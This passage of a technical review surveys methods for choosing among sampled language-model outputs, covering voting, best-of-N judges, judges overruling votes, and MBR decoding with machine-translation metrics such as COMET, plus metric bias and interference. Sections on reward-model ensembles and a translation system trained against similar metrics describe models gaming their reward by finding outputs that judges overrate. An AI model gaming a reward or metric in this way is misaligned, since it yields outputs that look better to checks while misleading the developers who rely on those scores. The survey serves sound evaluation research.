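Rakhsha and colleagues tested 30 setups, one for each combination of five benchmarks (500 questions each), three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and the two judges named above. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Majority-of-the-Bests gained over each alternative with 128 outputs and automatic group sizes. Each range covers six setups.

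| Benchmark | Gain over best-of-N | Gain over plain voting | Gain over weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 2.5 to 11.4 | 2.1 to 4.6 | 0.0 to 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, math | 1.1 to 5.3 | 3.7 to 11.6 | 0.3 to 9.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 1.5 to 7.7 | 2.3 to 14.7 | −2.7 to 12.6 |
| GSM8K | −0.9 to 3.4 | 0.6 to 3.6 | 1.6 to 12.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.8 to 0.9 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.7 to 42.1 |

The reported improvements over best-of-N in 25 of the 30 setups include two exact ties. In the other five setups, two on GSM8K and three on CommonsenseQA, the method lost by less than one point and by less than two standard errors. It beat self-consistency (plain voting) in all 30. That comparison is more impressive, since plain voting had beaten best-of-N in only ten.

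The losses plausibly occur because Majority-of-the-Bests has the judge choose from groups smaller than $N$, which gives up some of the judge's benefit. The judges were useful in all six CommonsenseQA setups, since Best-of-N already beat plain voting there. Rakhsha and colleagues found that smaller groups hurt performance the most where the judge is accurate and the model is rarely right.

With a third and newer judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, Majority-of-the-Bests beat best-of-N in 14 of 15 setups. The exception was CommonsenseQA, where it lost by 1.9 points, nearly four standard errors. Weighted voting beat Majority-of-the-Bests in five of the 15 setups, by up to 3.5 points. The size of a judge's score can carry information that a method loses if it keeps only the ranking.

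### Letting the judge choose among common answers

*Best-of-Majority*, a method from Di and colleagues, combines the two signals in a different order. It first discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then uses the judge's scores to choose among the rest.

The reason for the filter is a short piece of arithmetic. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the judge's average squared error over the outputs the model typically writes. An answer that makes up a share $\pi$ of those outputs contributes $\pi$ times its own squared error to that average, so its error can't exceed

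$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's score can be off by at most 0.2 for an answer that a quarter of the outputs give, but by the whole scale for an answer that 1% of them give. A judge that is accurate on average can therefore still be very wrong about rare answers, and best-of-N tends to select the ones it overrates.

Di and colleagues drew 500 responses per question from a small Qwen3 model on MATH-500, and scored each answer by averaging a math reward model's scores for the responses that reached it. The answer with the highest average was correct 83.6% of the time. Discarding answers that occurred only once raised this to 86.0%, and requiring at least eight occurrences raised it to 87.4%. Plain voting was correct 86.4% of the time, so most of the improvement only brought the method level with voting, and the remaining percentage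 point amounts to five questions. Their theory sets the minimum frequency at three quarters of the correct answer's probability, which nobody knows in advance.

### When the judge overrules the vote

A developer can also take a plain vote and then ask a judge whether to change the result. Each change that affects accuracy either corrects an error or introduces one, and overall accuracy reflects only the net effect.

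*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on plans for disaster-response analyses. Models wrote the plans by connecting specialized tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment. The judge, which had the tools' specifications, then reviewed the three most common plans for each task. Across nine sets of candidate plans for 183 tasks, it corrected 90 wrong votes and overturned 175 right ones. When the vote was wrong and a correct plan was among the three, the judge still found that plan half the time, compared with about 36% for a random choice.

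So how can a judge that does better than chance make things worse? It has far more right votes to spoil than wrong votes to fix. Let $p$ be the share of disputed questions on which the vote is right, $r$ the rate at which the judge corrects wrong votes and $f$ the rate at which it overturns right ones. Overruling helps only if

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions, and 686 of the debates ended in a two-to-one split. The majority was right in 511 of those and the minority in 175, so a judge improves on majority voting only if it corrects wrong majorities at more than 2.9 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. GPT-4o, reading the full debates, corrected 70 wrong majorities (40%) and overturned 94 right ones (18%). The ratio of those rates is 2.2, so accuracy fell.

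He and colleagues trained a small classifier on features of the debates, such as how often each side endorsed the other's arguments. It changed far fewer results, correcting 39 wrong votes and overturning 9 correct ones. Some of this advantage comes from tuning, because they chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With the best single cutoff for all six benchmarks, the improvement fell from 1.7 points to 1.1.

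Chen and colleagues let the judge intervene only when the vote was close, which removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain. The best cutoff, picked after the fact, added four correct results, but choosing the cutoff on some runs and applying it to another lost one correct result. The judge's wrong changes also made the plan longer 53% of the time, compared with 28% for its corrections, a bias that no cutoff on the vote addresses.

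A judge can also be at its worst on close votes, so its overall accuracy doesn't determine whether it helps where its verdict can change the outcome. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, took panels of seven sampled responses, marked each response right or wrong with an answer key, and replaced one mark with a judge's verdict. This can change the majority only when a panel is split four to three. On coding problems, a judge that was right 87% of the time overall, about as often as the panel's model, was right on only 36% of the 14 split panels, and using it lowered accuracy on those by 24.5 points. On math problems, a different judge was right 86% of the time both overall and on the 59 split panels, and it raised accuracy on those by 24.2 points. The procedure needs an answer key, so it can diagnose a judge but can't select answers. When Shu counted votes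 for actual answers instead, one harmful result on math shrank from −11.2 points to −0.9.

### Evidence that justifies a change

Ma and Zhang's comparison suggests that the source of the second opinion matters more than how much agreement is required to change the answer. Besides the programs described earlier, they tried more reasoning by the same model and by other models. They also varied how many of the eight attempts had to agree on another answer before it replaced the one chosen by vote. The table shows the net change in accuracy, in percentage points.

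| Source of the eight attempts | 5 agree | 6 agree | 7 agree | 8 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, reasoning again | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, writing programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

With programs, a threshold of five corrected 2.8 answers per 100 but introduced 0.7 errors, while a threshold of six introduced none. The net gains were similar, but the lower threshold was riskier. When all eight had to agree, so few answers changed that Ma and Zhang could not tell whether unanimity made the changes more reliable.

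Adding the strongest model's eight responses to the weakest model's vote raised accuracy by 14 points, to 83.6%, but a vote among those eight responses alone was right 84.0% of the time. Since the weakest model's responses didn't improve the vote, it makes sense to use the strongest model alone if it is affordable.

In separate evaluations, Ma and Zhang also tried judges that choose among existing answers. When a model had to unanimously reject its own majority answer and unanimously accept one alternative, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. Having a larger model choose among the five leading answers raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions.

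These results look worse for judges than the 30 setups in which Majority-of-the-Bests beat plain voting, though that method also lets a judge change the outcome. One difference is that its judge scores each output separately and an answer still needs support from many groups, whereas the judges in the overruling experiments decide with a single choice. The tasks and judges also differ, so no one has isolated the cause. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) reached a similar design without a judge in *ARBITER*. Most of their attempts to correct the vote directly made it worse. The method that worked keeps the vote as a starting point, has the model solve the problem again under competing interpretations, and adds up the evidence. In one case, the initial vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer, but the method switched to the correct one after further rounds favored it 13 to 8 and 4 to 0.

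A developer should let a judge overrule the vote only after testing it on questions with known answers and finding that, where the two disagree, the judge corrects clearly more errors than it introduces. Twenty disagreements may be too few to show this. If a judge changes 20 results and gets 13 right and 7 wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. Until the evidence is convincing, the vote should stand, and the effort is better spent on a check whose errors can differ from the model's, such as running a program.

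## Choosing the utility function, with evidence from machine translation

A developer cannot choose among summaries or letters by running a program or counting final answers, so the choice of output depends on the utility function. The best evidence on how to choose one comes from machine translation, where researchers have built quality metrics for decades, use them as utility functions in MBR decoding, and regularly pay professional translators to rate the results.

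### How metrics and people grade a translation

The older metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, only count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a reference. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" Half the words match a correct translation, but the speaker and the language are wrong.

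Learned metrics are neural networks that developers train on human ratings. COMET-22, a common choice, turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers and predicts a rating from them. CometKiwi-22 works without a reference, so it can score candidates one at a time. Google's MetricX metrics can work with or without a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built the 2025 version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by training a language model with 12 billion parameters first on quick overall ratings, then on a mixture of those and detailed error annotations.

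The error annotations use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each error, assigns it a category and labels it minor or major. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major error 5, so lower totals are better. If an annotator marked both mistakes in the Italian example as major, it would get 10 points. Because annotators have to look for specific errors, they are less likely to miss a wrong fact in a fluent sentence. In a lighter protocol, Error Span Annotation, annotators also mark errors but then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

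Raters don't always agree with each other. In the human evaluation at WMT25, the 2025 edition of the field's main conference, correlations between annotators who scored the same texts ranged from 0.17 for translation into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A single rating can therefore be unreliable, and the useful evidence comes from averages over hundreds of segments, which are usually sentences or paragraphs.

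A utility function has to rank different translations of the same text. When Lavie and colleagues tested metrics on this task, the best were chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 (which works much like BERTScore), ahead of metrics trained to predict human ratings, which these three were not. Language models used as judges were the best at ranking whole translation systems but did worse on individual segments. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. Their test also used human translations as references, whereas MBR decoding uses the model's own samples. Even so, a metric that ranks systems well may be a poor choice for choosing between translations of a single sentence.

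### Wrong numbers despite a correct majority

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR decoding to test metrics. If a metric penalizes some kind of error too lightly, MBR decoding with that metric should select outputs with more of those errors. They trained small models to translate between German and English and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction. The samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references.

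In one German sentence, a musician named Green left a band in 1970. With chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, MBR decoding returned a translation with the right year. With COMET, it returned "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another sentence, MBR decoding with COMET changed the name of Algeria's president from Tebboune to Tebboene. In several such cases that Amrhein and Sennrich noticed, most of the samples had the correct number or name, but the utility function gave that agreement too little weight.

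To measure how often this happened, they used a script to compare the numbers in each selected translation with those in the source. They then checked the mismatches by hand, because some are correct translations ("3 pm" can become "15:00"). The table shows the share of numbers with a genuine error.

| Utility function | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
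| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The 2021 version of COMET did worst, even though its developers had trained it to predict professionals' MQM scores. The pattern was similar for names. In English-to-German translation, people's names in the output matched those in the reference with a score of 62.4 out of 100 when chrF++ was the utility function, but only 54.2 and 53.3 with the two versions of COMET. Beam search, which does not compare samples, scored 70.0.

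Amrhein and Sennrich then measured COMET's sensitivity. They kept the 100 samples fixed, made one small change to a good translation, and recorded how far its average utility fell. With the 2020 version, changing a number lowered utility by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Replacing one digit in a German-to-English translation lowered it by 0.024. Two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so ordinary variation in wording could outweigh a wrong digit.

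Averaging over more samples can't correct this, because the metric makes the same error in every comparison. Suppose all 100 pseudo-references give the year as 1970, and each comparison takes 0.024 off the utility of a translation that gives it as 1980. The average penalty is 0.024, and it would be the same with 10,000 pseudo-references. If the wrong translation gains 0.03 from its phrasing, it wins, even though a vote among the samples on the year alone would reject it 100 to 0.

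COMET's developers designed it for comparison with human references, so poor pseudo-references might have explained the low sensitivity. To check this, Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations in place of the samples. Every change now lowered the score more, but changing a number still lowered it only about a fifth as much as changing a noun (0.068 against 0.360).

They also tried to repair COMET. They corrupted numbers and names in about 61,000 translations from its training data, lowered the ratings of the corrupted copies, and retrained COMET on the original data plus these examples. With the largest penalty, the retrained metric let fewer errors through, but for both numbers and names, in both translation directions, at least one of the two word-overlap metrics still did better. The metric's overall correlation with human ratings of translation systems changed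 by only 0.006 on average, so a developer who looked only at that correlation would have missed both the original weakness and the partial repair.

These were small models, and newer versions of COMET have replaced both of those used, so the error rates don't apply to current systems. But Lavie and colleagues report that metrics in 2025 could still give high scores to fluent text with irrelevant content, and correlated poorly with human judgment for languages with little training data.

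### Selecting with one metric and scoring with others

The choice of utility function also affects which automatic scores improve. In the English-to-German experiment described earlier, Soetedjo and colleagues used five metrics in turn as the utility function and scored the selected translations with all of them, plus CometKiwi. For four of the five, the table shows how scores under MBR decoding with 256 pseudo-references differed from the baseline without MBR decoding. Because each metric has its own scale, the numbers are comparable only within a column.

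| Utility function | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | **+0.9** | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| chrF | +0.1 | **+2.0** | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | **+7.4** | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | **+8.0** | +4.9 |

Each metric rises most when it is used to select the output. That alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the winner's curse has the same effect with any noisy measure. It matters more whether the gains on the other metrics are real. COMET looks like the best choice here, with gains on three of the four other metrics in the table, but the largest of those gains is on CometKiwi, a closely related metric, and the next largest is on BLEURT, another network trained on human ratings. These gains may reflect better translations or errors that the three metrics share.

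Word-overlap metrics also have weaknesses. Soetedjo and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about a committee that decided to postpone a meeting. The reference translation uses the German verb "verschieben", but MBR decoding with chrF selected a translation with "postponieren", which copies the English word and is not what a German speaker would say. This translation scored higher than the baseline on chrF but lower on COMET.

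### What human raters found

As Amrhein and Sennrich recount, Freitag and colleagues found in 2022 that human raters preferred translations selected by MBR decoding with BLEURT, a learned metric, to beam search outputs. This held only if the translation model was strong enough to produce good samples. Raters also clearly preferred translations selected with BLEURT to those selected with word-overlap metrics. These preferences are compatible with the errors in numbers and names, since a method can improve most sentences and still get more dates wrong.

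Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with a stronger model and got a less favorable result. They drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them with a range of metrics, using either MBR decoding or *quality-estimation (QE) reranking*. QE reranking is best-of-N with a metric that needs no reference translation. Human raters then judged 400 segments in each of six language pairs.

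Selecting translations with a single learned metric raised their scores on learned metrics, but the raters generally did not find them better than translations from greedy decoding. The metric used for selection overestimated the quality of the selected translations, and so did other learned metrics. Kovacs and colleagues call this *metric bias*. If a developer selects translations with COMET, a higher MetricX score may therefore be only weak evidence that the translations improved.

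The baseline had improved by 2024, which may explain why raters favored MBR decoding in 2022 but not in 2024. When a model's ordinary output is already good, selection has less to fix. By the formula for the winner's curse given earlier, half of a score advantage is real if quality and error vary equally among the candidates. If a stronger model makes the candidates more alike, so that the variance in quality falls to a quarter while the metric's errors stay the same, only a fifth is real. Another possible explanation is that Freitag and colleagues had trained their version of BLEURT to cope with very bad candidates. No experiment has separated these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

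Still, the later study is better evidence for a developer working with a modern language model, because it used such a model, covered six language pairs, and compared selection with the plain decoding method the developer would otherwise use.

### Larger searches with newer models

More recent experiments have used stronger translation models, though with automatic metrics instead of human raters. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to save computation by stopping the search once the best candidate's score levels off. Its results also show how selection changes as the number of candidates grows. The experiments ran MBR decoding with COMET-22 and QE reranking with CometKiwi-22, either on 512 candidates or with a stopping rule that could end the search after as few as 32. The translations were scored with several metrics, including GEMBA, in which a language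 model lists translation errors in the style of MQM. GEMBA scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

For Hy-MT2, a model specialized in translation, the results on the WMT24 test set were:

| Method | Score on the selecting metric | chrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, early stop | 0.8723 | 49.85 | −1.78 |
| MBR, 512 candidates | 0.8731 | 49.86 | −1.79 |
| QE reranking, early stop | 0.8290 | 48.77 | −2.03 |
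| QE reranking, 512 candidates | 0.8366 | 47.67 | −2.37 |

With QE reranking, the larger search raised the CometKiwi score and lowered both other scores, as one would expect if the search was finding translations that CometKiwi overrates. The larger search did not have this effect with MBR decoding. This is some of the most direct evidence that comparing candidates with each other makes a learned metric harder to exploit.

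The other two models show the same result, but more weakly. The larger QE search lowered chrF++ for all three models, by about one point each. It lowered the GEMBA score for TranslateGemma, from −2.98 to −3.12, but raised it for Qwen3, from −8.10 to −7.91. Results with MBR decoding stayed about the same for TranslateGemma and improved for Qwen3.

Agreement may not be the whole explanation, because the two methods used different metrics and CometKiwi scored translations without a reference. The comparison is also between larger and smaller searches, so it doesn't show that either method beats greedy decoding.

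For Hy-MT2, the metrics most like CometKiwi barely reflected the decline. Under QE reranking, XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, fell from 0.8814 to 0.8801, and MetricX stayed at 2.98. Only the scores from the word-overlap metric and the language-model judge changed noticeably. If Chen and colleagues had used only the usual learned metrics, the larger search would have looked harmless.

COMET-22 remains a common utility function, and researchers often use it to score the results too. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) did so deliberately in *When is more search useful?*, because they wanted to predict which sentences gain from more candidates. Under MBR decoding, where COMET-22 both selected and scored the translations, the translation model's uncertainty about its next word predicted those gains fairly well, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.69. Under QE reranking, where CometKiwi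 selected the translations and COMET-22 scored them, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.43. Garcia Gilabert et al. suggest that using the same metric for selection and evaluation partly explains the difference, and warn that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics.

### Combining several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues found a remedy that did hold up with human raters. They replaced the single utility function with an *ensemble*, a group of metrics used together to select a translation. The selected translations beat those from greedy decoding.

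The metrics' scores can't simply be added, because MetricX counts errors, so lower is better, while COMET scores run mostly from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Kovacs and colleagues averaged ranks instead. They ranked all the candidates on each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. An extremely good score on one metric therefore counts no more than any other first place.

Suppose five metrics each rank 128 candidates. A sound translation ranks tenth on every metric, for an average of 10. An exploit ranks first on the metrics that overrate it and 64th on the others. The table shows the exploit's average rank.

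| Metrics that overrate the exploit | Exploit's average position | Winner of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4 | Sound translation |
| 2 | 38.8 | Sound translation |
| 3 | 26.2 | Sound translation |
| 4 | 13.6 | Sound translation |
| 5 | 1.0 | Exploit |

Here the ensemble fails only if all five metrics make the same mistake. With a subtler exploit, it can fail when only three do. If those three rank the exploit first and the other two rank it 20th, its average rank is 8.6, which is enough for it to be selected.

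So an ensemble works to the extent that its members make different errors. Suppose $K$ metrics have errors with the same variance $v$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. If their scores are on a common scale, the error of the average has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, five metrics reduce the variance to 36% of $v$. With $\rho = 0.8$, five metrics reduce it only to 84%, and a hundred only to about 80%. Replacing one metric with a less similar one can therefore help more than adding many similar ones. Metrics' names don't reliably show how similar they are. Lavie and colleagues point out that COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 have the same training data.

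A varied ensemble of judges failed badly at WMT25. To decide which systems the annotators would rate, Kocmi and colleagues combined five judges for most language pairs: MetricX-24, XCOMET, CometKiwi and two prompted language models. They chose different types of judge to offset each other's weaknesses. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs that people then evaluated. The annotators gave its translations into Egyptian Arabic 3.2 out of 100, while GPT-4.1, which was well behind it in the automatic ranking, got 77.0.

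Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that estimate quality without a reference usually don't receive the name of the target language, so they would probably miss that mistake. The system's developers had also trained it with a larger version of XCOMET and a language-model judge as its rewards, and both resemble members of the ensemble. This was an exploit learned in training and not one that consensus selection let through. But an MBR ensemble with the same members would have had the same trouble with dialect. (Egyptian Arabic was an extreme case. Shy-hunyuan-MT came second with the annotators for Russian and Czech, and it was the best of the smaller open systems for ten language pairs.)

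### Evidence from reward-model ensembles

Developers of chat models have tried the same remedy, usually by averaging the scores of several reward models or taking the lowest. An early study by Coste and colleagues (2023), which used synthetic preference labels, concluded that this works well against reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and looked at specific exploits. It found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several of the exploits, because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

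The same paper compared two kinds of members. The first kind started from the same pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning, the later training on preferences. The second kind also differed in pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, and worked better. Members that share their pretraining share its internal representation of language. If that representation barely distinguishes 1970 from 1980, no amount of fine-tuning with different random settings is likely to make the members distinguish the two years. Amrhein and Sennrich similarly suspect that retraining only partly repaired COMET because its underlying network had learned nearly identical representations for different numbers.

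Unfortunately, the ensembles that need the least compute are those whose members have the most in common. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews this work, describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in a final layer. It also cites a comparison in which members with small separate adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the final layer.

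Training puts more pressure on an ensemble than selection does, because the model can keep adjusting until it finds outputs that every member overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school math with several language models as evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The same thing happened with one evaluator, although the combined reward was smoother. Selection only chooses from a fixed set of samples, which may be why metric ensembles did well with Kovacs and colleagues' raters.

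Ensembles also multiply the computation needed to compare every pair of samples. A metric that needs no reference adds only one score per sample, so an ensemble that mixes such metrics with pairwise ones takes less computation and is probably more varied.

Soetedjo and colleagues propose reducing metric bias using only one metric. They arrange the pairwise utilities in a matrix, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and use singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simpler patterns. They keep the few strongest patterns, discard the rest as noise, and use the cleaned matrix to select an output. They report substantial gains on other metrics when the selection metric is a neural network, and less success when it measures word overlap.

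The method should help with erratic scores for individual pairs. It is unlikely to help with a candidate that the metric overrates against every pseudo-reference, like the hotel sentence that BLEURT matched with almost anything. Such a candidate raises a whole row of the matrix, and the method preserves strong, regular patterns like this.

### Checks before choosing a utility function

The easiest check is for sensitivity to facts, and Amrhein and Sennrich's procedure works for any kind of text. A developer takes a good output, changes one important detail, such as a number, a name or a "not", and compares the loss in average utility with the usual gap between the first- and second-ranked candidates. If the loss is smaller than the gap, the utility function can't reliably keep the error out. In that case, checking facts separately is safer when a program can extract them. The developer can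 discard candidates whose numbers disagree with the source, or take a vote on the number, and let the utility function choose among the rest.

It also matters whether the metric takes the source text as input. A metric that compares only the samples cannot detect a mistake they all share. Including the source makes detection possible but does not guarantee it, since the COMET versions that missed wrong years also had the source sentence as input. The instructions matter too. Juraska and colleagues now give MetricX the source and target languages, and the country where dialects differ, which a metric needs to distinguish Egyptian from Modern Standard Arabic. For a language model that compares essays or summaries, the equivalent is to include the user's full request in every comparison.

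The utility function should also be independent of the other judges in use. If a developer has trained the model against a metric, the samples may already contain whatever that metric overrates, and selecting with a similar metric will favor it again. The developer also shouldn't use the same metric to select outputs and to measure whether selection helped. Two metrics are more likely to make different errors if they differ in training data, underlying network or scoring method, but it is better to test this directly. If people have rated some of the outputs, the developer can put the ratings and the metrics' scores on the same scale, subtract the ratings from each metric's scores, and check whether the resulting errors are correlated. This is more informative than correlating the scores themselves, because two metrics' scores can agree closely when both are accurate.

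## Testing whether a selected output is really better

A judge that selects outputs cannot also measure whether selection helped, because the winners' scores would be high even if the judge scored at random. Suppose a judge gives each of 16 outputs a random score from a normal distribution. The highest score will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, but the winner will be no better, on average, than any other output.

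The problem is less obvious with MBR decoding, because the metric compares candidates with pseudo-references during selection and with human references when a developer grades the result. But the same network produces both scores, so if it overrates a candidate against almost any reference, both scores are too high.

A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different errors. Let the errors of judges A and B be normally distributed, unrelated to quality, and correlated at $\rho$. If selecting with A raises A's average error by $\Delta$, B's average error rises by

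$$\rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,\Delta$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads of the two judges' errors. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.6, a spurious gain of 1 point on A brings a spurious gain of 0.6 on B.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem *metric interference*, where a metric influences a system's outputs and then the same metric or a related one grades them. They tested for it with Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel, where several of them work. For each source text, they drew 20 candidates from the 7-billion-parameter version and ran MBR decoding with different metrics. The table shows the English-to-Chinese results, scored against human references. Lower MetricX scores are better.

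| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | **88.38** | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 1.29 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. A developer who checked the COMET gain with CometKiwi or MetricX would also have seen an improvement. In an earlier study of ordinary systems, people preferred the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time when the gap exceeded one COMET point. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high for translations selected with COMET.

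The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since chrF also penalizes good translations that are worded differently from the reference. English to Chinese also had the largest drop of the four translation directions tested. In the other three, chrF fell by only about one point.

The scores of individual translations are more informative. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, without any selection, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. With COMET selection, they did so for about 63%. Disagreement was only somewhat more common, but almost all of it now came from COMET rising while chrF fell, which happened for about a third of all translations.

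The correlation between two metrics' scores is not a reliable guide to whether selection will inflate both. On the English-to-Chinese test set, COMET's scores correlated more strongly with chrF's (0.67) than with CometKiwi's (0.56), yet selecting outputs with COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi. COMET and chrF may usually agree because both use the reference. COMET and CometKiwi are neural networks with similar architectures and training data, which may be why their scores rose together.

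Language models used as judges have the same problem. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pombal and colleagues also selected outputs with Prometheus, the judge from the chat experiments described earlier, and with InstructScore, a language model trained to find and explain errors. InstructScore gives negative scores, and those closer to zero are better.

| Decoding | chrF | COMET | Prometheus | InstructScore |
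|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 46.99 | 80.78 | **4.06** | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | **−4.86** |

Selecting with either language model raised both models' scores but lowered COMET and chrF scores. Someone who used one model to select and the other to check would have reported an improvement.

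Pombal and colleagues then compared COMET with human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 translation competition, also for English to Chinese. They looked at the larger Tower-v2 with COMET selection and GPT-4 without it, measuring each system's lead over four weaker systems. COMET again exaggerated Tower's advantage relative to the human ratings. This comparison isolates the effect of selection less well than the others because Tower and GPT-4 differ in many other ways. A direct test would have had people rate Tower's output with and without COMET selection.

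Interference also occurs when a metric is used to filter training data, but it was milder in that setting. Pombal and colleagues trained small Gemma models on 80,000 sentence pairs out of 10 million. For English to Chinese, choosing the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random raised the CometKiwi score, and it also raised chrF from 24.4 to 26.6. A gain that also appears on a metric as different as chrF is more likely to be real.

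### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called *MintAdjust*, which replaces the inflated score with a prediction from other metrics. It first learns how the metrics relate to each other on translations that nobody selected with COMET:

$$\text{COMET} \approx f(\text{chrF},\ \text{CometKiwi},\ \text{xCOMET},\ \text{MetricX})$$

It then applies $f$ to the selected translations and replaces their actual COMET scores with the results. If ordinary translations with similar scores on the other four metrics average 87 on COMET, a selected translation with a COMET score of 89 is given about 87 instead. The function $f$ is a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, and fitting it requires no human ratings.

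The other metrics may be inflated too, as the table above shows for CometKiwi and MetricX. Pombal and colleagues expect them to be less distorted than COMET, and hope that combining several of them reduces the remaining distortion.

They tested the method on WMT24 data for 11 language pairs. Tower-v2 with COMET selection had ranked first in all of them according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. For each comparison between Tower and another system, they calculated

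$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|$$

where each $p$ is the p-value of a test of whether Tower is better, based on human ratings or on the metric. The result is 1 when the metric is exactly as confident as the human ratings justify. The table shows averages over all of Tower's rivals, and over only the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

| Method of scoring | All rivals | Strongest rivals |
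|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Against all rivals, MintAdjust's accuracy was higher than COMET's by a negligible 0.0001. Against the strongest rivals, it was higher by 0.007. Switching to MetricX was slightly worse than keeping COMET. MintAdjust did better than COMET in seven language pairs, the same in two and worse in two, but a large loss in English to Ukrainian, where its accuracy was 0.715 compared with COMET's 0.814, canceled most of the gains.

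The score depends heavily on the input metrics. The best of 18 versions used only metrics that need a reference. It learned from all the other systems in the competition and scored 0.866. That is a real improvement over COMET, but Pombal and colleagues selected this version using the same data they scored it on. Versions with only reference-free metrics scored 0.820, below COMET, and versions with only word-overlap metrics scored between 0.60 and 0.65.

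MintAdjust also fails when its inputs are all wrong in the same way. For Japanese to Chinese, against the strongest rivals, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each scored 0.212 and chrF scored 0.788. These two scores add up to 1, as they would if the three learned metrics gave Tower a 100% chance of having won every comparison and chrF gave it a 0% chance. MintAdjust scored 0.266, barely better than the learned metrics. chrF was no more reliable in general, since it scored 0.019 for English to Czech.

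### Automatic and human ranks at WMT25

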